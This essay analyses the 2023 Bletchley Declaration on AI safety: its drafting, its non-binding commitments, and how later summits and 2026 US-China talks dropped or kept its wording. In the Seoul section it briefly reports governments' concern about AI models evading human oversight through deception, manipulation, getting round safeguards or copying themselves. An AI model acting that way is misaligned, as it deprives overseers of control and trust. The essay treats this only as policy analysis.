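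The match with the G20 wording makes it harder to credit any clause to one government. Any of the 16 parties that had accepted that wording in New Delhi could have proposed it, or a British drafter could have reused it to save time.

### What governments had said in public

Several governments had publicly backed the ideas in the balancing clauses before the summit opened. No particular phrase is known to come from their speeches or papers, so every link below between a government and a clause is an inference.

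China's position on development is the best documented. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs page dated 20 October, urged countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" and called for assistance to developing countries to narrow the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Wu, the Chinese vice-minister, repeated much of it in his speech at Bletchley. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes his call for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, and NDTV reported his remark on equal rights to develop AI. Both statements are almost word for word the initiative's, so the speech and the initiative are one piece of evidence for what Beijing wanted.

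The Declaration includes some items from China's list. In paragraph 6 the signatories mention "bridging the digital divide" and welcome "development-orientated approaches" that could help developing countries with "capacity building" (training people and setting up institutions). Paragraph 2 includes climate and biodiversity, which are both in the initiative, among the hoped-for benefits. Milligan and Deutsch did not report either as part of the draft's list, although their summary may have been incomplete. The Declaration leaves out the initiative's more contentious demands, such as open-source release of AI technologies and an end to "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain. It also does not promise developing countries a larger say. If Chinese negotiators asked for all of this, they mainly got the parts that nobody had reason to oppose.

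India's record on the pro-innovation clause is less straightforward. India held the G20 presidency when the leaders adopted the clause's original wording. At Bletchley, its minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar called AI "the next big opportunity", according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). But he also warned that governments had let social media innovation get ahead of regulation, which had led to toxicity and misinformation, and he wanted more accountability for harm to users. That argument supports paragraph 3 at least as well as the pro-innovation sentence. He also said he did not understand phrases such as "AI for good", and asked, "Is there an AI for bad?" The Declaration twice uses "for good and for all", a phrase from a heading the G20 adopted under India's presidency.

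Ministers from the three African signatories spoke mainly about development. In the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), a press release issued on the day of the Declaration, Kenya's Eliud Owallo hoped that developing countries would not be "left behind in the AI revolution". Rwanda's Paula Ingabire wanted Africans to be "producers, not just consumers". Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* reports that Nigeria's Bosun Tijani spoke at the summit of both a "historical opportunity" and the need for safe, ethical and inclusive development. All three would have had reason to welcome the sentence on developing countries, but they made these remarks after the negotiators had finished.

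The evidence about Brazil comes mostly from its actions as a G20 member, including accepting the New Delhi wording. In ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, President Lula calls for "development-oriented" AI governance, which resembles the Declaration's phrase. But he said this in 2026, so it is weak evidence of what Brazilian diplomats wanted in 2023.

France may have seen "pro-innovation" as some protection for open models. Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) reported that the French government "fought hard for open source". It quoted the minister Jean-Noël Barrot warning against discarding open source "upfront", but did not specify whether this fight was over the declaration's wording.

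American officials left less evidence of their views on the wording. According to NBC DFW, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, praised voluntary commitments by American companies and wanted "policy alignment across the globe", which is consistent with almost any clause on cooperation. President Biden's executive order, which dealt with AI in housing, policing, healthcare and the labour market, is a better guide to the American view of present harms. An American negotiator could hardly have objected to paragraph 3 two days after Biden signed the order.

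### A bargain, a dilution or a belief

One explanation for the pairing is that Britain used the sentence on development to win the consent of countries with little frontier AI of their own, since a text on catastrophe alone would have offered them very little. Britain also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa on the same day, with £38 million of its own money and the rest from partners including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation.

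This account is plausible but lacks evidence of an exchange. No government is known to have made its signature depend on a clause, and the press release does not link the money to the Declaration. The programme's backers are unlikely to have arranged five years of funding for research laboratories, training and datasets in order to win three signatures. The African signatories had also taken an interest in AI without waiting for British help. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and, according to Condia, had set aside about 76.5 million dollars for it over five years, compared with about 100 million dollars for the whole British-led programme. Signing also had almost no downside for these governments, so they may have needed little persuading. A September draft without the development sentence, followed by a request to add it, would be good evidence of a bargain, as would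 a negotiator's recollection that a delegation had threatened to stay away.

The 211 words on benefits evidently did not soften the message for the public, since newspapers went straight to the word "catastrophic" and some overstated the claim. The sentence on catastrophe contains no reference to benefits and no "however". Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) argues that "pitching a large tent" generally leads to "incessant dilution of language". That remark is about the New Delhi declaration of 2026, which had 89 endorsers and, according to MeriTalk, a different tone from Bletchley's, so it applies only loosely to a text with 29 parties.

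The dilution argument is stronger when applied to regulation, because a government that wants to avoid rules for frontier AI can cite the pro-innovation sentence. Evidence that negotiators had shortened the warning to make room for the benefits, or had moved it down from the opening, would support the argument more generally, but the October excerpts contain none.

Amnesty International made nearly the opposite complaint, that alarm about the future had drawn attention away from present harms. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, published by PoliticsHome, two Amnesty staff members called the references to human rights "mere lip service" because the text did not mention governments' obligations under existing human rights law. They were right that it omits these obligations. Paragraph 3 only lists human rights among the things that need attention, although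 many of the signatories already had binding duties to protect them. The copied list supports their suspicion that the drafters had given the subject little fresh thought.

The simplest explanation is that governments believed AI brought both risks and opportunities. The G20 leaders had mentioned benefits and risks in one sentence before the British circulated their October draft. China's initiative, published for its own purposes, opens with "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks". A week after the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that seizing the benefits required tackling the risks. Britain was also spending on both. It had set up a taskforce to test frontier models, and *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported a £118 million skills programme announced just before the summit.

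Public statements are imperfect evidence of belief, since ministers rarely tell an international audience that a technology is all danger or all promise. Private briefings would be better evidence, especially if they weighed the same benefits and risks in the same terms. For Britain, sincere belief in both the risks and the opportunities explains the pairing well, because its officials put opportunities in the draft and its government funded both. The evidence for a bargain is strongest for the sentence on development, which has the least to do with frontier safety and closely matches what China and the African ministers were publicly asking for. But the British could have written that sentence unprompted, since they were about to launch a development programme of their own.

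## What the text committed governments to do

The strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration is "resolve", which appears four times. The declaration never says that its signatories "agree", "undertake" or "commit" to do anything. Most of the remaining text, including the passages on catastrophe and on the benefits of AI, describes what governments believed in November 2023 or what they wanted companies to do.

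### From "note" to "resolve"

The main verb of a clause determines how much a government accepts by signing. Diplomats have no official scale for these verbs, but the Declaration's six main verbs rank roughly from "note", the weakest, which puts a subject on record without approving of it, to "resolve", the strongest, which announces a decision to act.

| Verb | Example of what follows it | Paragraph | What the clause does |
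|---|---|---|---|
| Note | The "relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" on principles and codes of conduct | 5 | States a belief |
| Welcome | Policies that could help developing countries to build AI capacity | 6 | States a belief |
| Recognise | That countries "should consider the importance" of pro-innovation regulation | 5 | States a belief |
| Encourage | "All relevant actors" to be open about their plans to limit harmful capabilities | 7 | Addresses companies |
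| Affirm | That developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | 7 | States a belief about companies |
| Resolve | To "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | 5 | Promises conduct |

The signatories used "affirm" five times, more than any other verb in the table. In paragraph 4, for example, they affirm that it is "especially urgent" to understand frontier risks better. A government that accepted this sentence and then did nothing for three years would look inconsistent, but the sentence contains no promise for it to break.

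Two other passages concern future conduct without using "resolve". In paragraph 8 the signatories write that their agenda "will focus on" a shared scientific understanding and risk-based policies, and in the last sentence they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". With the three specific resolutions, on cooperation, research and dialogue, these make five promises. The fourth "resolve" introduces a general promise to work together for trustworthy AI, which is so broad that a government could hardly break it.

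### Why the promises are not legally binding

An agreement between governments binds them in law only if they intend it to. The UN's International Law Commission was still working on guidance about this in June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the Commission's drafting committee's definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. A clause stating that the text is not binding normally settles the matter. The Declaration has no such clause, so a lawyer has to infer the governments' intention from other evidence.

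The International Law Commission's *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) lists possible evidence of whether an agreement is legally binding, including the terms used, registration with the United Nations, and provisions for settling disputes. It also mentions final clauses, which cover matters such as when a treaty takes effect and how a state can leave it. The Declaration has no final clauses and no procedure for disputes, and the UK government published it as a "policy paper".

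The Declaration's vocabulary also suggests that it is non-binding. In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department's treaty office advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", to prefer words such as "should" and "intend to", and not to call the participants "Parties". The Declaration is consistent with all of this, whether or not the negotiators had the American advice in mind. It departs from the guidance only by using "will", as in "will need to work together" and "will focus", which the office recommends avoiding because it could cause confusion. British practice is similar. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the UK Foreign Office, gave a workshop in Vienna a list of substitutes for treaty language, which replaces "agree" with "accept", "approve" or "decide" (Hill, 2024).

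This custom may explain why "must be", in the October draft's sentence on how to develop AI, became "should be" in the Declaration. A lawyer checking the text might have proposed the change as a matter of routine. But "must" remains in paragraph 7, where safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", so any such check cannot have been thorough. The change also mattered less than it seems to, because neither version specifies who has to make AI responsible, and without that even "must" would have been hard to enforce politically.

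A non-binding text is also quicker to approve. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes such documents as political commitments outside the country's treaty-making process. A treaty could hardly have been ready in time for the summit.

### The political weight of a non-binding promise

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries made commitments on subjects including economic cooperation and human rights without accepting legal duties. The legal scholar Oscar Schachter then wrote a classic account of such promises, *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977). He explained that a government which breaks a non-binding promise owes no compensation and cannot be taken to court for it, but is not free to behave as if it had promised nothing.

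Within a government, the promise should work as an instruction to officials, who may have to change national practice to fit it. Other governments gain a right to criticise conduct that departs from the agreement, even on a subject that used to be purely domestic. Schachter noted signs that efforts to monitor the human rights provisions of the Helsinki accord had already helped to change some signatories' policies. He also cited a 1908 agreement in which Japan promised to limit the emigration of labourers to the United States. Both countries observed it for nearly two decades, although they probably did not consider it binding.

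By this reasoning, Kenya may ask the United States or China what it is doing about frontier risk, and neither can properly dismiss the question as none of Kenya's business. But to claim a breach, Kenya would need to identify something in the Declaration that the other government had failed to do. The Japanese government's commitment was more specific, since it knew which emigrants it was supposed to stop.

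### What would break each promise

A simple test of a promise is to ask what a government could do that would clearly break it. The answers for the Declaration's five promises are these:

| Promise | A clear breach | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Intensify cooperation on frontier risks | Withdraw from all international work on them | Identify a grave risk and take no action |
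| Pursue the two-point agenda | Refuse on principle to study the risks or to have any policy on them | Replace strict rules with voluntary ones |
| Support a research network | Forbid its scientists to take part in any such network | Give the network no money |
| Sustain a global dialogue and continue research | Boycott every forum where governments discuss AI, or end all its research on frontier safety | Skip the AI summits and discuss AI at the G20 |
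| Meet again in 2024 | Join the others in letting the year pass without a meeting | Stay away from a meeting that the others hold |

A government would have to withdraw almost completely before another could accuse it of clearly breaching the first four. "Intensify" at least means that cooperation should increase, but governments had cooperated so little on frontier safety before November 2023 that one additional meeting would count as an increase.

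The fifth promise is the only one with a date, so anyone could check on 1 January 2025 whether the signatories had met. But "look forward to" expresses an expectation, and the other governments could still have met if one had stayed away.

President Trump's revocation of the Biden executive order in January 2025 probably did not break the second promise, though a critic could call it a retreat from "risk-based policies". The Declaration never required that order, paragraph 8 allows countries' approaches to differ, and the signatories did not specify what a risk-based policy has to contain. A government that announced it would have no policy on frontier risk would be harder to defend.

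### Three phrases that leave room

The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the Declaration, most importantly in paragraph 5, where the signatories resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The qualifier applies only to acting. If a government's testers discover that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, the government has promised to work with others to understand that risk, but it may decide for itself whether a response is appropriate. Without the qualifier, it would have to act, although the text would still not specify how.

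The phrase "national circumstances" appears twice, both times with "applicable legal frameworks". It is obviously justified, since Rwanda and the United States could not sensibly adopt the same policy on frontier AI. It allows the EU to legislate while Britain relies on voluntary arrangements. But a government can also use it to excuse doing less, for instance by arguing that its industry is too young to regulate. The negotiators could have let countries choose their own methods while requiring each to have advanced models tested in some way. That would have left governments most of their freedom and given others a specific commitment to check.

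All four sentences with "resolve" also refer to "existing international fora", meaning bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. This may have reassured governments that the British were not trying to set up a rival. It also lets a government count meetings it would have attended anyway towards its commitment. A delegation that discusses AI at the G20 each year could plausibly report that it is sustaining a global dialogue.

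The negotiators also loosened the wording on evaluation metrics. The draft that Milligan and Deutsch saw listed "clear evaluation metrics" among the subjects governments would work on, while the Declaration has "appropriate evaluation metrics". An evaluation metric is a measure of what a model can do, such as the share of attempts in which it breaks into a protected computer network. Outsiders can judge whether a metric is clear by checking whether two laboratories would get the same result from it. The word "appropriate" leaves governments more discretion because it depends on the metric's purpose, and a government may consider its own metric appropriate even if it is vague.

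There was also a scientific case for choosing "appropriate" over "clear". Nobody in 2023 had settled methods for testing frontier models, so governments could not be sure of producing clear metrics. A clear metric can also be useless, such as a multiple-choice score that doesn't predict what a model will do in practice. But "clear and appropriate" would have covered both concerns and kept a standard that others could apply.

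### The testing statement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, a smaller group produced a more specific text. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea), the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. China and 17 other states that had accepted the Declaration the day before were not among them.

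| | Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 states and the EU | Ten states, the EU and leading AI companies |
| Who sees that models are tested | Developers have a special responsibility | Governments have an "increasing role" for models developed in their countries |
| When | Across the AI lifecycle | Before and after deployment |
| What the tests cover | Not specified | National security, public safety and serious harm to society |
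| Sharing of results | Not specified | With countries where the model will be deployed, if this is safe and appropriate |

If a California company plans to sell a new model in Japan, then under the testing statement the American government should make sure that someone outside the company tests the model before its release, and it plans to share the results with Japan. If the company released the model without outside testing, Japan could point to a specific passage that the United States had disregarded. Under the Declaration, Japan could only remind the United States that developers have a strong responsibility for safety.

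The testing statement is also qualified. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and they "will plan to" collaborate, which is weaker than saying they will. The statement has no provision for a model that fails a test, so a government could receive an alarming result and let the release go ahead without departing from the text.

British officials described the result in stronger terms than the participants used. According to the summary the UK government wrote as chair, companies agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. In the testing statement, the companies only join governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests. They may have promised more in person, and the summary records separate commitments to work with the new British institute.

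### What became of the promises

The governments kept their one dated promise, to meet again in 2024, by holding a summit in Seoul that May. Further summits took place in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The Declaration names no hosts, but Donelan announced the Korean and French meetings in her opening remarks on the day it was published, as Computer Weekly reported, so the arrangements were evidently in place before the summit began. A week later, ministers told the UK Parliament that Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would hold the next full one after a year. The French meeting came three months late, so without Seoul the signatories would have had no summit in 2024.

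Britain originally wanted a meeting every six months, but the gaps between summits were more than six months, almost nine months and then a year.

Most of the other results that people associate with Bletchley came from different texts or from decisions by single governments.

| Result | What the Declaration contains | Where the decision came from |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A shared scientific understanding of risk; no mention of a report | Agreement on 2 November, recorded in the chair's summary |
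| National AI safety institutes | "Relevant public sector capability" | Each government |
| Network of safety institutes | Support for a research network | A smaller group of governments at Seoul |
| European and American laws on frontier models | Risk-based policies of each country's choosing | Legislatures |

The British proposal that Milligan and Deutsch saw in October was for an annual summary of existing research, written by academics whom the participating countries would nominate. Governments left it out of the Declaration but endorsed it separately the next day. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. The latest edition appeared in February 2026. Of everything that followed the Bletchley summit, the report comes closest to carrying out the agenda's first point, but the signatories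 could have pursued that point through conferences or joint studies instead.

Britain's AI Safety Institute was a national project. In the testing statement, the UK Government calls it the country's own contribution and says its first task is to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models. The United States and several other countries set up their own institutes. In 2025, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

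A network of institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was the nearest equivalent to the "internationally inclusive" research network of paragraph 9. Kenya belonged to it, but China and most of the other signatories did not, so it was hardly inclusive. Paragraph 9 also allows for "plurilateral" collaboration, meaning among some countries but not all, so a small network can still count towards the promise.

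The chair's summary also records ideas that went much further than either agreement. Several participants suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that governments should test models early in training, or set limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. The participants agreed only to discuss these ideas again at later summits. Their inclusion in the summary does not show that the governments that accepted the Declaration also accepted them.

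### Platitudes or a process

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an article by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, gave the harshest early verdict. It called the Declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI" and argued that its only commitment, to work together for trustworthy AI, relied on existing initiatives. In 2021, 193 states had already agreed to a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, so the Declaration was not the first global text on AI. The article considered the testing statement more promising, provided that the companies actually cooperated.

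Much of this is fair. The signatories created no new institution, and the breach test confirms that they ruled out little. The charge of platitude fits the opening paragraphs especially, since the drafters took much of their wording from the G20. But the article omits the other three resolutions, which include specific promises on frontier risk and a research network. These promises are weak, but governments had made very few on the subject before.

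Supporters of the Declaration valued it mainly as a beginning. British ministers told Parliament that its ambitions "cannot be rooted in a single moment" and pointed to the meetings ahead. In *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the law firm Bird & Bird took a middle position. It considered the text a clear signal of intent, but expected no overnight change in British law and wanted to know how the text would become policy. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, argues more generally that non-binding principles on AI have real influence and are likely to shape later regulation.

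Events have supported the ministers' prediction that the work would continue, but they are weaker evidence that the Declaration caused this. The next two hosts had offered to host before the text was published, the expert report rested on a separate agreement, and Britain would probably have built its institute anyway. The summit clearly started a process, and the Declaration gave it a written purpose that both China and the United States had accepted.

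If governments cited the Declaration when they asked one another for something, as they did with the Helsinki accord, that would show the text had an influence of its own. New Zealand provides modest evidence of a different kind. It joined almost a year after the summit, too late to gain from the opening-day publicity, and its joining helped the signatories keep their promise to broaden cooperation "with further countries".

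## Whether later agreements kept the wording

None of the four texts that governments issued at the next three AI summits contains the word "catastrophic". By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, governments had also dropped the word "risk". These omissions weaken the claim that the Bletchley Declaration set down norms in language that later governments could build on. Clifford hinted at this hope when he spoke of having captured something in writing.

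Once governments have agreed on wording, it is easier to repeat in later texts. If a country had proposed the sentence on catastrophic harm for the next summit's text, a government that had accepted it in 2023 could hardly have called it alarmist without explaining what had changed. For the same reason, dropping a phrase can suggest that a government has changed its mind. This is weak evidence, though, if a new host drafts from scratch and nobody proposes the old phrase, because no government has then had to refuse it. The Bletchley drafters had themselves reused agreed language when they copied the G20's eleven concerns almost unchanged.

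### The words in the later texts

| Text | "catastrophic" | "severe" | "loss of control" | "frontier" | Mentions Bletchley | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes | – | 28 states and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | The summit only | Ten states and the EU; not China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | The summit only | 27 states and the EU; not China |
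| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | The summit only | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency; China, the US and the UK |

The AI Seoul Summit produced two of these texts. Leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May, and a larger group of ministers issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). The ministers' list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had accepted the Bletchley Declaration, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

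The numbers for Paris and New Delhi come from the lists attached to the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). Other counts differ slightly. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories for Paris, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 for New Delhi, perhaps because some governments added their names late.

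Of the 28 states that accepted the Declaration in 2023, 22 are on the Paris list and 26 are on the New Delhi list. Most of the states that accepted the word "catastrophic" therefore later endorsed texts without it.

The absence of "loss of control" from later agreements is less significant, because the phrase was never in the Declaration, which refers instead to "issues of control".

Three of the four texts mention the Bletchley summit, but none mentions the Declaration. The leaders at Seoul refer to "the work laid out" at Bletchley Park, and in the same document they name the OECD's AI principles, a G7 code of conduct for AI developers and a UN General Assembly resolution. The Paris signatories name UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, but only commend "the role of" the Bletchley summit. Drafters who were already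 listing earlier agreements by title could easily have added the Declaration.

### Seoul: a milder word with more behind it

The Seoul Ministerial Statement uses "severe" eight times, always about risk. The word is weaker than "catastrophic" in ordinary English, but the statement ties it to particular abilities of AI models, which the Bletchley Declaration does not do with its own adjectives.

One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is narrower than the Declaration's "deliberate" harm, which could also come from a state.

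The other is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. "Propensity" means a tendency to do something, as opposed to the ability to do it. Under the ministers' wording, a model that could deceive its testers but never tried to could pose a severe risk, and so could one that kept trying and failing.

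In late October 2023, negotiators cut from a draft of the Declaration the idea of AI systems that "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Seven months after that draft, 27 states and the EU accepted a similar sentence about AI systems that escape human oversight, which was more detailed than the draft excerpt.

The idea returned in a text that China did not join, but this is too little evidence to conclude that China had blocked it at Bletchley. Brazil and Ireland had also left the group, officials had had more time to study the subject, and Bengio's team had just published its interim report. In October 2023, prominent Chinese scientists had also signed stronger language about AI escaping human control, though as individuals.

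The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of a model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A model that can guide an amateur through the production of a nerve agent could be over such a threshold even if its developer has added filters that block every such request, because the risk is assessed as if the filters were absent. The developer would then have to show that its protections work.

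The ministers set no thresholds themselves but expressed an "ambition" to develop proposals for them before the Paris summit, working with companies and researchers. The UK government presented this as a first in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

Some phrases from the Bletchley Declaration were reused at Seoul. In the Declaration, the developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wrote that they were "reaffirming the particular responsibility of developers", and the leaders there also used "particular responsibility", extending it to organisations that deploy frontier AI. Diplomats use "reaffirming" to repeat agreed language, and it presents the claim as settled. This is the best single piece of evidence that the Declaration worked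 as its supporters hoped. However, both Seoul texts dropped the word "strong", and the Paris and New Delhi texts don't mention the responsibility.

Another phrase, governments' "increasing role" in testing, came from a statement that ten states and the EU accepted on Bletchley's second day. At Seoul, ministers from 27 states repeated "our increasing role" and applied it to external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. The same ten states and the EU were the only parties to the leaders' Seoul Declaration. So the smaller group's statement was at least as useful a source for later negotiators as the Bletchley Declaration, which China had joined.

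### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement has different priorities, including access to AI in poorer countries, open models, market concentration, jobs and energy use. The only kind of risk it names is to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and its signatories promised to keep addressing that risk. They used the weak verb "note" for the safety commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits.

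The United States and Britain, which had both accepted the Declaration and both Seoul texts, did not sign the statement. Reuters reported that day that the Americans gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, prime minister since July 2024, said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". HCAMag reports a more specific British complaint, that the statement offered too little on global governance. If anything, this complaint suggests that Britain wanted a more demanding text, and it was not an objection to strong language about risk.

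A year later, governments from both sides of that split accepted the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the text appeared late on a Saturday, a day later than most people had expected. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "risk", "safe" or "safety". The signatories come closest to the subject when they say that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important".

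This is the only one of the texts for which a late draft has survived in full. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised version that the Council's secretariat sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, just over a week before the summit. It is almost identical to the published declaration, and the words about risk are already missing. The late publication therefore probably had little to do with the wording, and the hosts may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements.

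The omission at New Delhi is more significant because later agreements did keep another phrase. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Seoul leaders welcomed it, and the same adjectives appear in both Seoul texts and in the Paris statement. Unlike the sentence on catastrophe, the phrase was short and flattering, and nobody had a reason to object to it.

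The New Delhi signatories wrote of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI instead, which keeps two of the three familiar adjectives but omits "safe". A drafter may have preferred another list. But every UN member at New Delhi had accepted "safe" two years earlier, while only 28 states and the EU had ever accepted "catastrophic", so the absence of "safe" is less likely to be chance.

The UN has also become a competing forum for the subject. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN-led Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The more of this work moves to the UN, the more likely negotiators are to take their wording from UN resolutions, which have the support of far more governments than the Declaration does.

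### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no other government is a party to it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of controls, from monitoring inside each company to oversight by a committee of its board.

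The conservative Western Journal quotes the accord at greater length than any other American news site. In the passages quoted in its article *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories refer to "frontier models" and promise to monitor their "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Those passages do not mention Bletchley or use the words "catastrophic", "severe" or "loss of control".

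The accord overlaps somewhat with paragraph 4 of the Declaration, where the governments also mention the frontier, alignment, cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is poor evidence of borrowing, because AI companies had used "frontier" and "alignment" before the summit, and all the accord's signatories except Trump were company executives using their industry's usual terms.

On the same day, Trump ordered his officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and "non-statutory documents", as far as the law allows. An American negotiator who follows the order can no longer easily repeat a sentence from the Declaration, or from any other text on AI, without changing the name of the technology.

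China has responded politely to the new term but has not adopted it. After talks in Washington in late September, Trump wrote that Xi Jinping seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed, but the ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence".

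The two governments had by then begun discussing the subject directly. China's commerce ministry said a first dialogue on AI had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

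Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The words that each side used around that meeting were these:

| Speaker | Date in November 2026 | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary | 10 | The two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" |
| Xi | 19 | Both countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control |
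| Trump | 19 | The United States opposed global regulation of AI |
| Bessent | 20 | The presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Bessent's first remark is from The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and his second is from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's words are from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Trump's are from EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

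Human control is the common theme and also one of the Declaration's themes. But it was the theme of Wu's speech at Bletchley Park too, so Xi had a Chinese precedent and did not need to draw on the Declaration's "issues of control". Neither leader is on record as mentioning Bletchley or catastrophe.

According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which relays Reuters, Trump told NBC that he and Xi Jinping both thought some minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point joint declaration in Shenzhen. The report lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform, with nothing on AI.

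### Why the words changed

The word "catastrophic" disappeared in May 2024, when Sunak and Biden were still in office and Britain was co-chairing the Seoul summit, so a change of government in London or Washington cannot explain its loss. The drafters are also unlikely to have dropped it to please Beijing, since China joined neither Seoul text. The incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems cannot explain it either, because they did not become public until more than two years later.

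The remaining explanation is the drafters' aims. The Korean and British organisers had set three priorities, safety, innovation and inclusivity, which left less room for the worst case. The ministers' interest in thresholds probably mattered too. An official can imagine testing for a "severe" risk, such as a model giving substantial help to a weapon-maker, whereas "catastrophic" describes an outcome that everyone hopes never to observe. This is an inference from the finished texts, since no drafts from Seoul are public. It fits the ministers' statement better than the leaders' declaration, which uses neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

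The host's agenda is again the most natural explanation for the wording of the Paris statement. France wanted a summit on the public uses of AI, and the statement reads like a list of French initiatives. Pressure from the Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks before, is a less likely explanation because the United States did not sign. It could have asked for cuts before declining, but nobody has reported that it did.

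The New Delhi wording is harder to attribute to the host alone. India organised the summit around seven themes, nearly all of them about spreading AI's benefits, and the February draft shows that this structure was in place early. But one theme was the trustworthiness of AI systems, and a section on that would normally mention risk. The signatories instead recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that suited an American administration that disliked regulation. The British and American governments had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, and a host that wanted the Americans back after Paris had good reason to avoid the word. The change of government in Washington therefore very likely contributed, although no document shows an American request.

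Rivalry between the United States and China cannot by itself explain why "catastrophic" appears in the Bletchley Declaration but not in the New Delhi text. Both countries accepted both texts, and the rivalry was present each time. It was already intense in October 2023, when the United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley Declaration.

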